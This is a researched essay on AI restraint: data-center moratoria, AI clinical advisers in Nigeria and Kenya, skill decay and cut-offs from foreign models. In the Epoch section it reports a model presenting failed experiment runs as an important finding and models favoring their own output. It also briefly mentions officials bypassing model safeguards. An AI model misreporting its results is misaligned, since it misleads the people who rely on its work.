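Local governments in the United States have recently adopted many similar freezes. *Moratorium Nation*, a dataset of these pauses, lists a few from 2018, when communities in Washington State tried to hold back cryptocurrency miners. Hardly any followed until 2025, when developers began to approach places that had no zoning rules for data centers. Most of the pauses last 6 to 12 months. By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods.

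In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that it covers projects that need more than 50 MW, and that large projects were seeking grid connections for more than 12,000 MW at the time. The pause lasts up to a year. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month pause earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it.

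Texas, where developers can usually build quickly, followed in August. The governor stopped new data centers from connecting to the main state grid until officials had audited every project in the queue. The queue totaled an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about the output of 474 typical nuclear power plants, so developers will probably never build most of these projects. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). By mid-November, the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data-center permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

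Voters have mostly supported such limits. They favored restrictions or bans in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on November 3 counted in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Two weeks later, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the country, paused approvals for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026).

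Most of these places are responding to residents' objections to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, rather than trying to restrain AI. Those residents would probably accept the same computers somewhere else. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 is closer to technological restraint. It would stop the construction of new data centers nationwide until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Congress has not passed the bill.

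There is still little evidence that the moratoria have moved data centers abroad. McGuireWoods cites an estimate that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects, but the delayed projects may still go ahead in the same place, and the blocked ones may never be built anywhere. In August 2026 a developer near Atlanta dropped its plans for a data center and decided to build housing on the land, as WSB-TV reported in *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). A company that can't build in one county can also try another, much as American stem-cell researchers could move to California, but a nationwide freeze would remove that option.

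### How long a developer will wait

A company facing a freeze has to weigh the wait against the time needed to start again elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay would reduce that value by $543 million, a doubling of electricity prices by $441 million, and the loss of typical state tax breaks by $338 million.

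Delay is expensive because such a data center earns nearly 200 million dollars a month at full capacity. Cheap land or labor saves little, because about 80 percent of the investment goes into chips and other computing equipment, whose prices are similar everywhere.

A country can lose data centers without banning them. In the model, the time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because the German grid is so congested.

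A one-year pause would raise the American figure to 36 months and move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But these times don't include finding land or getting the first permits. A developer with a site in New York would have to do both again in Finland, which would remove much of the benefit of moving. A short pause should therefore mostly affect projects that haven't chosen a site yet, whereas a permanent cap gives every developer a reason to leave. The Carnegie researchers call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private, and they trust the ranking of the factors more than the exact amounts.

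A government that can connect data centers to the grid quickly has leverage over their owners, much as one with cheap power does. If it can connect a data center a year sooner than its neighbors can, it could charge the owner several hundred million dollars more and still be the better choice. A restraining society could use this leverage to attract a few data centers on strict terms, but only if it was willing to approve them quickly.

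### Building in the Gulf and Latin America

The Emirates rank first in the Carnegie model, but that ranking excludes the war between the United States and Iran. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. By one estimate, the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million. In the model, the Emirates would fall to sixth in a long war, about 8 percent behind the United States.

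Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with those attacks, then covers risks that also exist in peacetime. A host government could legally require a company to hand over data or change how it operates. Spies could steal a model's weights. If many of a country's AI systems depended on data centers abroad, the host could use that dependence in a dispute, and moving them would be slow and costly. Google's charitable arm helps fund the project, and Google builds data centers in many countries, but Brookings doesn't conclude that companies should or shouldn't build overseas.

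American companies are also expanding in Latin America. An August 2026 opinion article in The New Republic argues that they may move there to escape public anger at home. It cites a 142 percent increase in Mexico's data-center capacity between 2024 and 2026, a $4.8 billion campus in Querétaro and a Google data center in Uruguay worth about $850 million. But Google announced the Uruguayan project in 2024, and the developer of the Querétaro campus announced it in September 2025, ten months before New York's moratorium. Cheap land and plentiful renewable power were attracting this investment to the region before any American state had imposed a pause. Residents of Querétaro already blame data centers for blackouts and water restrictions, so the industry may face opposition there too.

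### Which AI computing could move as mining did

AI computing is less mobile than Bitcoin mining in most respects, though it varies with what the computers are doing:

| | Bitcoin mining | Training AI models | Running AI models for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hardware | Easy; many Chinese miners did it every year | Chips can move, but their buildings and grid connections can't | The same, although a small model needs few chips |
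| Nearby users | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful when speed matters |
| Power | Cheap power, even at small sites | A very large supply in one place | Can come from many sites |
| Chip supply and export rules | Owners could take machines out of China | US rules restrict chip exports | US rules restrict chip exports |

The miners needed only about six months to recover, largely because they could plug their machines in wherever there was spare power. A 100 MW data center uses as much electricity as about 44,000 Malaysian households, and its chips need elaborate cooling. If a country suddenly banned such data centers, the owners could ship the chips abroad, export rules permitting, but might wait years for somewhere to run them. Six months without operating would cost up to 1.2 billion dollars in revenue, and the chips would lose about 16 percent of their value if they depreciate by 30 percent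 a year.

Owners therefore have good reason to keep existing AI chips in place as long as the law allows, and to install new ones in another country.

Training is the easiest kind of AI computing to place abroad, because nobody is waiting for an answer and the owner can copy the finished model anywhere. Long research jobs and other work without a deadline are similarly easy to place abroad. But training the largest models requires so much power in one place that few countries can supply it soon. Such training would also be hard to continue secretly after a ban, because large data centers are difficult to hide.

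Distance adds little to the time a chatbot takes to answer. A signal in an optical fiber takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers and back, while a long answer can take many seconds to generate. A country could therefore have most of its office work done by machines in a neighboring country. Brookings argues that companies benefit from running trained models near their users because answers arrive sooner, but this benefit is greater for voice conversations and the control of robots or vehicles, which are more sensitive to delay.

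Small open-weight models would be the hardest to ban. A few machines in an ordinary building can run one, and a government would have as much trouble finding them as China had finding its remaining miners. Brookings notes that standard AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while some other designs, such as Cerebras's very large chips, would be harder to steal.

### Whether the service leaves with the site

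Europe uses a great deal of AI without hosting much of it. The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and the United States has about 75 percent, but Europeans can use American models over the internet. Businesses in Singapore can use data centers in Johor. A society that limits data centers can usually still use computing services hosted abroad, as long as the supplier is willing to provide them and the connection works.

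A small country that relied on machines in one foreign state would have no control over interruptions caused by that state's wars, power cuts and laws. Miners in Kazakhstan had to stop when the government shut down the internet for a week, and drones cut the power to Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The country could reduce the risk by using data centers in several countries, or by keeping enough compute at home for its hospitals and power grid.

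A shortage would be harder to insure against. If there isn't enough compute for everyone, the company or the host government decides who gets it first. Brazil's proposed REDATA program, still under debate in August 2026, would give data centers tax incentives but reserve 10 percent of their processing capacity for the domestic market. If other host countries copied it, foreign customers could find less capacity for sale during a shortage.

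A country that loses a data center may not lose many experts. An official in Selangor, another Malaysian state with many data centers, told reporters that the centers cost a lot to build but had done little for the local economy. Selangor now asks developers to source 30 percent of their content locally, in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

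## Trials and tests: whether AI can stand in for absent experts

Giving an expert a compute-equivalent assumes that AI can do her work. Some of the best evidence comes from African clinics, where experts are already scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so health workers with much less training see many patients. Researchers in Nigeria and Kenya gave such workers an AI adviser to test whether it improved their care.

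### An AI adviser in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 660 visits to two private clinics in the city of Kano in early 2025. The 21 health workers had three-year diplomas and said they would normally have referred 77 percent of these patients to a doctor. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, sent it to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for comments, and then revised it. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, then graded the two unlabeled versions of the plan. Because of a software error, the doctors' grades were usable for fewer than 500 of the visits.

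The doctors found something wrong with 64 percent of the first versions of the plans. The AI's comments led health workers to change the prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and the diagnoses for 41 percent. After 95 percent of visits, the health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the share of plans with an error fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Health workers left out a needed medicine slightly less often, but they also ordered more tests that the doctors considered useless. The AI prompted 42 extra tests for anemia and urinary infections, only two of which were positive.

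Specialists who read only the written notes rated the AI's help more highly than the doctors who saw the patients. Abaluck and colleagues picked 59 patients whose first plans looked especially harmful to the doctors, or whose two plans differed sharply in quality, and asked specialists in family medicine to grade the notes. The specialists thought the AI had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met those patients saw a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The specialists may know more about long-term risks such as high blood pressure, or the doctors may have better understood what would help the patient in front of them. A study that grades only written notes can therefore make AI advice look more useful than it seems to a doctor who saw the patient.

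### The Penda Health trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger trial in which the health workers treated the patients themselves. It ran between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers chose 52 of the 103 officers at random to receive AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit.

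Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but either difference could be due to chance. They estimated the effect of AI at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

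The officers' notes improved more clearly. An expert panel read the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that it judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71 percent higher with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of almost 40,000 visits at Penda, reports 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Both results come from written records, so they have the same weakness as the specialists' grades in Nigeria. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

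Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognize a possible heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The AI helped, but the infant's care still depended on Njeri's examination and on a specialist.

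In both countries, AI helped someone who already had medical training. A newer trial, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), also enrolled only practicing physicians. None of these trials can show how patients would fare with AI and no trained person. The African trials used models from early 2025 that newer models have far surpassed, so they are better evidence of how people handle AI advice than of how good that advice is now.

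### Who can tell good advice from bad

Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize, judge and apply outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the idea in 1990 to explain why some companies make better use of other people's inventions, and argued that it depends mostly on what a company's staff already know. A chemical company's own research therefore produces discoveries and also keeps chemists on the staff who can understand what universities and competitors discover. A company that stops doing research may save money for years, then miss an important invention because nobody there understands it. A country that loses its experts could have the same problem with foreign AI.

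The Nigerian data give some idea of what this judgment is worth. Abaluck and colleagues used a second AI model to label whether each recommendation would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's or moved it further away. Their counts imply that the health workers followed these shares of each kind:

| Recommendations about | Closer to the doctor's plan | Further from the doctor's plan |
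|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to patients | 34% | 11% |
| Everything, including the notes themselves | 37% | 34% |

The health workers followed good recommendations hardly more often than bad ones. They told the two apart fairly well for advice to patients but very poorly for laboratory tests. One health worker received an AI recommendation to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

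Health workers were weak judges of the AI's prescription recommendations, but their choices were still better than accepting every recommendation. Per 100 patients, the AI made 49 recommendations that would have brought the prescriptions closer to the doctor's and 43 that would have moved them further away. Accepting them all would have produced a net improvement of 6, compared with 10 from the health workers' choices and 49 from perfect judgment. This calculation treats the doctor as always right and every recommendation as equally important, but it suggests that most of the possible benefit depended on having someone who could choose well.

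The Kenyan officers more often made the opposite mistake of not acting fully on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers fully followed only about 20 percent. The panel thought 72 percent of the officers' decisions were unjustified, and most of those must have involved this mistake. Agweyu and colleagues note that this may have weakened the tool's effect on patients.

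Absorptive capacity should matter less for routine advice as AI improves. If 99 of every 100 recommendations are right, a health worker who follows all of them will do well without understanding them. But someone still has to give the AI the right information. When Abaluck and colleagues reran their AI with the doctor's observations of each patient instead of the health worker's, it made about a quarter more good recommendations about laboratory tests and about a seventh fewer bad ones. Part of a doctor's expertise is knowing what to look for, and the AI could not make up for what the health worker had missed.

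Even where experts remain, they may not use AI well. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. It also cites a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions. The most encouraging result for a country whose senior people have left comes from customer support, where AI raised productivity mainly among less experienced staff, though the quality of the most skilled workers' service fell slightly. But customer support is much easier to learn than medicine, and the staff still had an employer who knew what good service looked like.

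### AI working alone

If people with some training add so little to the AI's advice, a country might do better to let AI handle whole jobs. Epoch AI tests whether AI can do so by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results as it would an employee's. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work on every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision.

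One of the errors came in a small experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run on other AI models. Astra gave the models so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Epoch's researchers recognized the mistake, but a reader without research training might have believed the finding.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to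 better work by people, so a country could not safely use these models to check their own results.

Other tests point the same way, though some of their results are for older models:

| Test | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, such as architecture and animation | Claude Fable 5 matched a professional on 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from office projects that last several weeks | Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on 3% |
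| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design | 12% in early November 2026 |

The first of these results comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the second from The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report the third in *GDPx*. They chose tasks that are hard for the best models, so a low score doesn't mean AI fails at 88 percent of ordinary professional work.

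AI is improving quickly on these tests. When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best AI matched professionals on only 2.5 percent of projects. Eight months later, the figure was about 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because AI could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and now partly automates that work. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that such tasks are more self-contained than real jobs, so even a high score would not mean that AI could fully replace a person.

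The management professor Ethan Mollick is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds important gaps, but they are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. If he is right, a country without experts may benefit from AI more often than before but find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong.

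All these tests compare AI with a professional, but in a country that has lost its professionals, the alternative to AI may be no expert help at all. A ministry with no designer might be glad to have a cluttered chart that Epoch's designers would reject. But a false research finding or a flawed bridge design could be worse than none. AI can therefore replace departed experts soonest where mistakes do little harm, or where the country can check the result without an expert, as it sometimes can with software by running it.

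### When people stop practicing

AI could also weaken the experts who stay. Singh and colleagues cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4 percent of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, but the drop is large for people with years of experience.

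Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire an expert's skills. In one experiment, programmers who used AI while learning a new software library were, on average, little faster than those who learned without it, and were worse at reading and debugging code without help. High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than classmates who had never had it, but scored lower than them after researchers took it away. In both cases, AI did some of the work without training people to do it themselves. A lack of good successors could do more harm in the long run than the first departures, as in Germany after 1933.

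A country that always has good AI may not need doctors who can find every adenoma unaided, just as it doesn't need accountants who can do long division quickly. So results like these don't mean that people should avoid AI. Unaided skill matters when the AI fails, is given an unusual case or becomes unavailable. Singh and colleagues model how a company should weigh that risk.

Their model has two periods and concerns workers who do a task less well than AI does. Let α be what AI produces when it works, s what the worker produces alone, and π the probability that AI fails. If the company leaves everything to AI and uses the worker only when it fails, a simplified version of expected output is

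$$(1-\pi)\alpha + \pi s$$

Suppose α is 0.9, s is 0.6 and AI fails 5 percent of the time. Expected output is then 0.885. If the worker gets out of practice and s falls to 0.3, expected output is still 0.87. The company could prevent the decline by giving the worker more to do now, but that would lower output, because AI does the work better. Because the loss from the decline is so small, many companies would let the skill fade.

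A country has more to lose than this calculation suggests. A company plans for occasional failures, but if a foreign supplier withdrew its AI, output in this example would fall to 0.6 with practiced workers and 0.3 without them in every company that relied on it. No single company has much reason to protect the country against that. This is an inference from the model, which covers only companies, but it gives governments a reason to require some practice without AI. Singh and colleagues mention several methods that institutions already use, such as making people handle a minimum number of cases before getting access to AI, or commit to a judgment before consulting it. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI on it.

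The model also changes the usual account of why people leave. When workers can't move, a company invests most in its least skilled people, because they have the most to learn and would be the weakest fallback. When workers can move, it may invest more in skilled workers, who value further skill and will move to jobs that provide it. If workers care little about gaining skill, mobility makes companies invest less, since a trained employee may leave for a competitor. The paper has no data on which case is more common.

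Skilled people might leave a country where AI does all the interesting work for one where they can still learn. A society that keeps AI out of some occupations might therefore retain ambitious doctors or engineers, even if they could earn somewhat more abroad.

### Letting a skill disappear on purpose

A society that gives up a technology may want some of its expertise to fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that even expertise in nuclear weapons could fade. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, according to the definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is what people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has fully written down, and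 perhaps nobody can. People pass it on mainly by working together.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge was crucial to developing nuclear weapons, based on the history of how the weapons spread and the recollections of their designers. If design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, much of that knowledge would be lost. Anyone who later wanted such weapons would still have the documents but would have to reinvent part of the technology. They call this uninvention in an important but qualified sense, since reinventing is slower and less certain than copying but still possible.

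The writer Jonathan Schell argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a reply by Christopher Ford, who accepts that this may be true but says that a former nuclear power could find it terribly hard to relearn what it once knew. The two views are compatible. A determined country could eventually build the weapons again, but a delay of some years could give other countries time to respond.

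Lost know-how is only one obstacle to rebuilding a weapons program. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes such a program as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Making disarmament hard to reverse means taking apart the whole system. A country that dismissed its weapons designers but kept the institutions and the belief that it needed such weapons would have a reason to train new designers.

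Talent flight can help a society maintain its ban on a technology. When specialists in the banned field leave or change profession, fewer people at home press for the ban to end, and a later government would need longer to reverse it. But the society also loses absorptive capacity: it has fewer people who could recognize the banned work if someone resumed it in secret, or judge how dangerous a neighbor's program had become. It may also lose skills that other fields need, since specialists usually have skills beyond the banned field.

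AI could undo this kind of forgetting. A model that has learned only from documents has mostly explicit knowledge, which would have survived anyway. It may still speed up relearning by helping beginners understand old records and suggesting what to try next. The bigger change would come from AI that learns by practice, for example by running experiments or observing experts at work. Even if its know-how could not be put into words, it would be stored in a file that anyone with access could copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument requires practical knowledge to disappear when people retire, but knowledge stored this way would remain.

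The Nigerian trial suggests that AI had not reached that point in 2025, at least in medicine, where its advice still depended on what a trained person could see and hear. If AI does get there, a society will want it to preserve the know-how of its doctors and power engineers, but not that of specialists in the field it has banned. The society can forbid companies at home to create such a record, but it can't stop laboratories abroad. As long as specialists there continue the work, a future government could hire them or rent the AI that learned from them.

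## Cut-offs of knowledge and models: what happens when foreign expertise is withdrawn

A country that relies on work done abroad can lose expertise when it is cut off from that work, even if all its own experts stay. AI models are too new for anyone to know what a long cut-off would do. But the First World War and its aftermath separated scientists in rival countries for more than a decade, and *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how much this reduced their output.

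### When scientists lost touch with enemy research

World War I split science into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues until 1926. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication, according to stamps in the university's library. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100.

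The share of citations that went to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 percent. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers, which suggests they weren't simply refusing to cite an enemy. Iaria and colleagues conclude that most of them didn't know about the newer work.

To measure dependence, Iaria and colleagues looked at what scientists in each field and country had cited before the war. They were most interested in frontier research, which they defined as the most-cited 1, 3 or 5 percent of papers in a field. Of the frontier papers that American biochemists cited, 32 percent came from the Central camp, mainly Germany. For American biologists it was only 6 percent. In simplified form, the output of scientist i in year t is

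$$Y_{it} = \beta\,(\text{Out}_i \times \text{After}_t) + \gamma\,(\text{In}_i \times \text{After}_t) + a_i + y_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Out is the share of prewar citations in the scientist's field and country that went to frontier research from the opposing camp. In is the share that went to friendly foreign countries, and After is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The terms a and y account for the scientist's usual output and for conditions that affected everyone in a given year. If β is negative, scientists who had depended on the enemy's research lost more output than those who had depended on research from home.

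The data cover 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914. American biochemists published 33 percent fewer papers a year after 1914 compared with American biologists. Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on foreign research, published 55 percent fewer than scientists who had relied only on frontier research from home. Before the war, a scientist in a dependent field had about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of publishing work that led to a Nobel nomination. After 1914 that chance fell to roughly zero.

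The war also disrupted research in other ways, but the results were similar when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, some of whom were developing poison gas, and when they accounted for fighting and deaths in each country. The method measures only how much more the dependent scientists lost than the others, so if isolation also hurt the biologists, the full damage was larger.

Two further results matter for a country that relies on foreign AI. Losing access to the top 1 percent of research reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 percent, so second-best knowledge was a poor substitute. The damage also outlasted the cut-off: German journals reached Harvard almost as quickly in 1927 as before the war, but by 1930 the scientists who had depended on foreign research had still not caught up with the others.

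### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The first well-studied cut-off from an AI model was much shorter, and the users' own government imposed it. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the activity of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Among developers who listed an employer or other organization, Italians became about 50 percent less likely to release new software in the first two working days after the ban, then returned to normal. The ban had no clear effect on developers who listed no organization.

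A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that result with a larger analysis of more than 36,000 users, which added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners answers with errors they couldn't spot, or just distracting them. Experienced developers did slightly worse at routine work such as fixing reported bugs.

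*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. The studies measure output differently, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but neither this estimate nor the revised analysis suggests that Italian programming nearly stopped.

Many Italians also got around the ban. Google searches for VPNs jumped, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Developers had legal alternatives, since the ban did not affect GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, or the rival chatbots Claude and Bard.

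A similar ban would do much more harm now. In April 2023, ChatGPT was four months old and everyone who used it at work remembered how to manage without it. By late 2026, AI agents were doing whole programming jobs. If AI does a share *a* of a team's work and the people can't work any faster without it, losing it cuts output to 1 − *a* of its former level. The loss would be hard to detect if *a* were 5 percent, but at 80 percent the team would finish only a fifth as much. The team could reduce the damage by doing its most valuable jobs first.

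VPNs would also help less, because they can get around a block based on the user's location but not a decision to switch the model off for everyone.

### Who can withhold a model

In June 2026, Anthropic had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it received a letter issued under the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instructing it to shut off both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

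The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain because people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. The harm was probably also small because the models had been out for only three days and few customers could have come to depend on them. The same order would do much more damage if it covered a model that hospitals had been using for a year.

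Governments can also decide who gets a new model. Anthropic had offered its Mythos cybersecurity model to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

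A country that switches to Chinese models may face similar controls from China. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both the United States and China as tightening control over the most powerful models.

Companies sometimes hold models back on their own initiative. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic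 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Existing customers lose nothing in a pause like this. Denmark would fall behind Anthropic and any partner with early access, but not behind other countries that also had to wait. The risk is greater if companies or governments make such pauses permanent for only some countries.

Some countries never have access. Kreitmeir and Raschky listed China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where people could not use ChatGPT in 2024, although some of their governments had banned it themselves. People in these countries know in advance that they can't rely on the service, so they are less likely to make a hospital or a tax office depend on it.

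### Why a second supplier helps more than a third

The simplest protection is to use more than one company's models. How much this helps depends on whether the companies are likely to stop at the same time. Let p be the chance that any one company withdraws its service in a given year for its own reasons, and c the chance that their common government orders all of them to stop. With n suppliers, the chance of losing them all is

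$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

Suppose p is 5 percent and c is 2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has enough cases to estimate them. With one supplier, the risk is 6.9 percent a year. Adding a second supplier reduces it to about 2.2 percent, but adding a third reduces it only to 2.0 percent. To reduce it further, the country needs a supplier that answers to a different government.

The June order applied to a single company, so anyone who also used another company's models could have kept working. But switching takes effort, because someone has to find out whether the new model does the old jobs equally well and where it makes different mistakes.

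The new supplier also needs spare capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after introducing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. If the United States cut off many countries at once, they would all turn to the few remaining suppliers in the same week.

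### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

No foreign company or government can switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded.

Such a model is less capable than the best that companies offer over the internet, but not by much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they were released.

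The comparison includes only publicly available closed models, so the gap between open-weight models and what companies have internally may be larger. The measured gap also depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging several years of progress by one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. They still consider recent open-weight models capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

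Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by how long the tasks they can do take people. It found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could do tasks 1.74 times as long. When a closed model could handle a 12-hour task, an open-weight one could handle a task of about 7 hours.

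The same arithmetic shows how quickly a stored copy would fall behind. If a country downloads the best open-weight model and then gets nothing newer for t months, closed models can do tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{(4.4 + t)/5.5}$$

After a year the factor is about 8, if progress continues at that pace. A country that relies on a stored copy therefore has to keep replacing it, which it can do only while developers keep releasing new models. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it.

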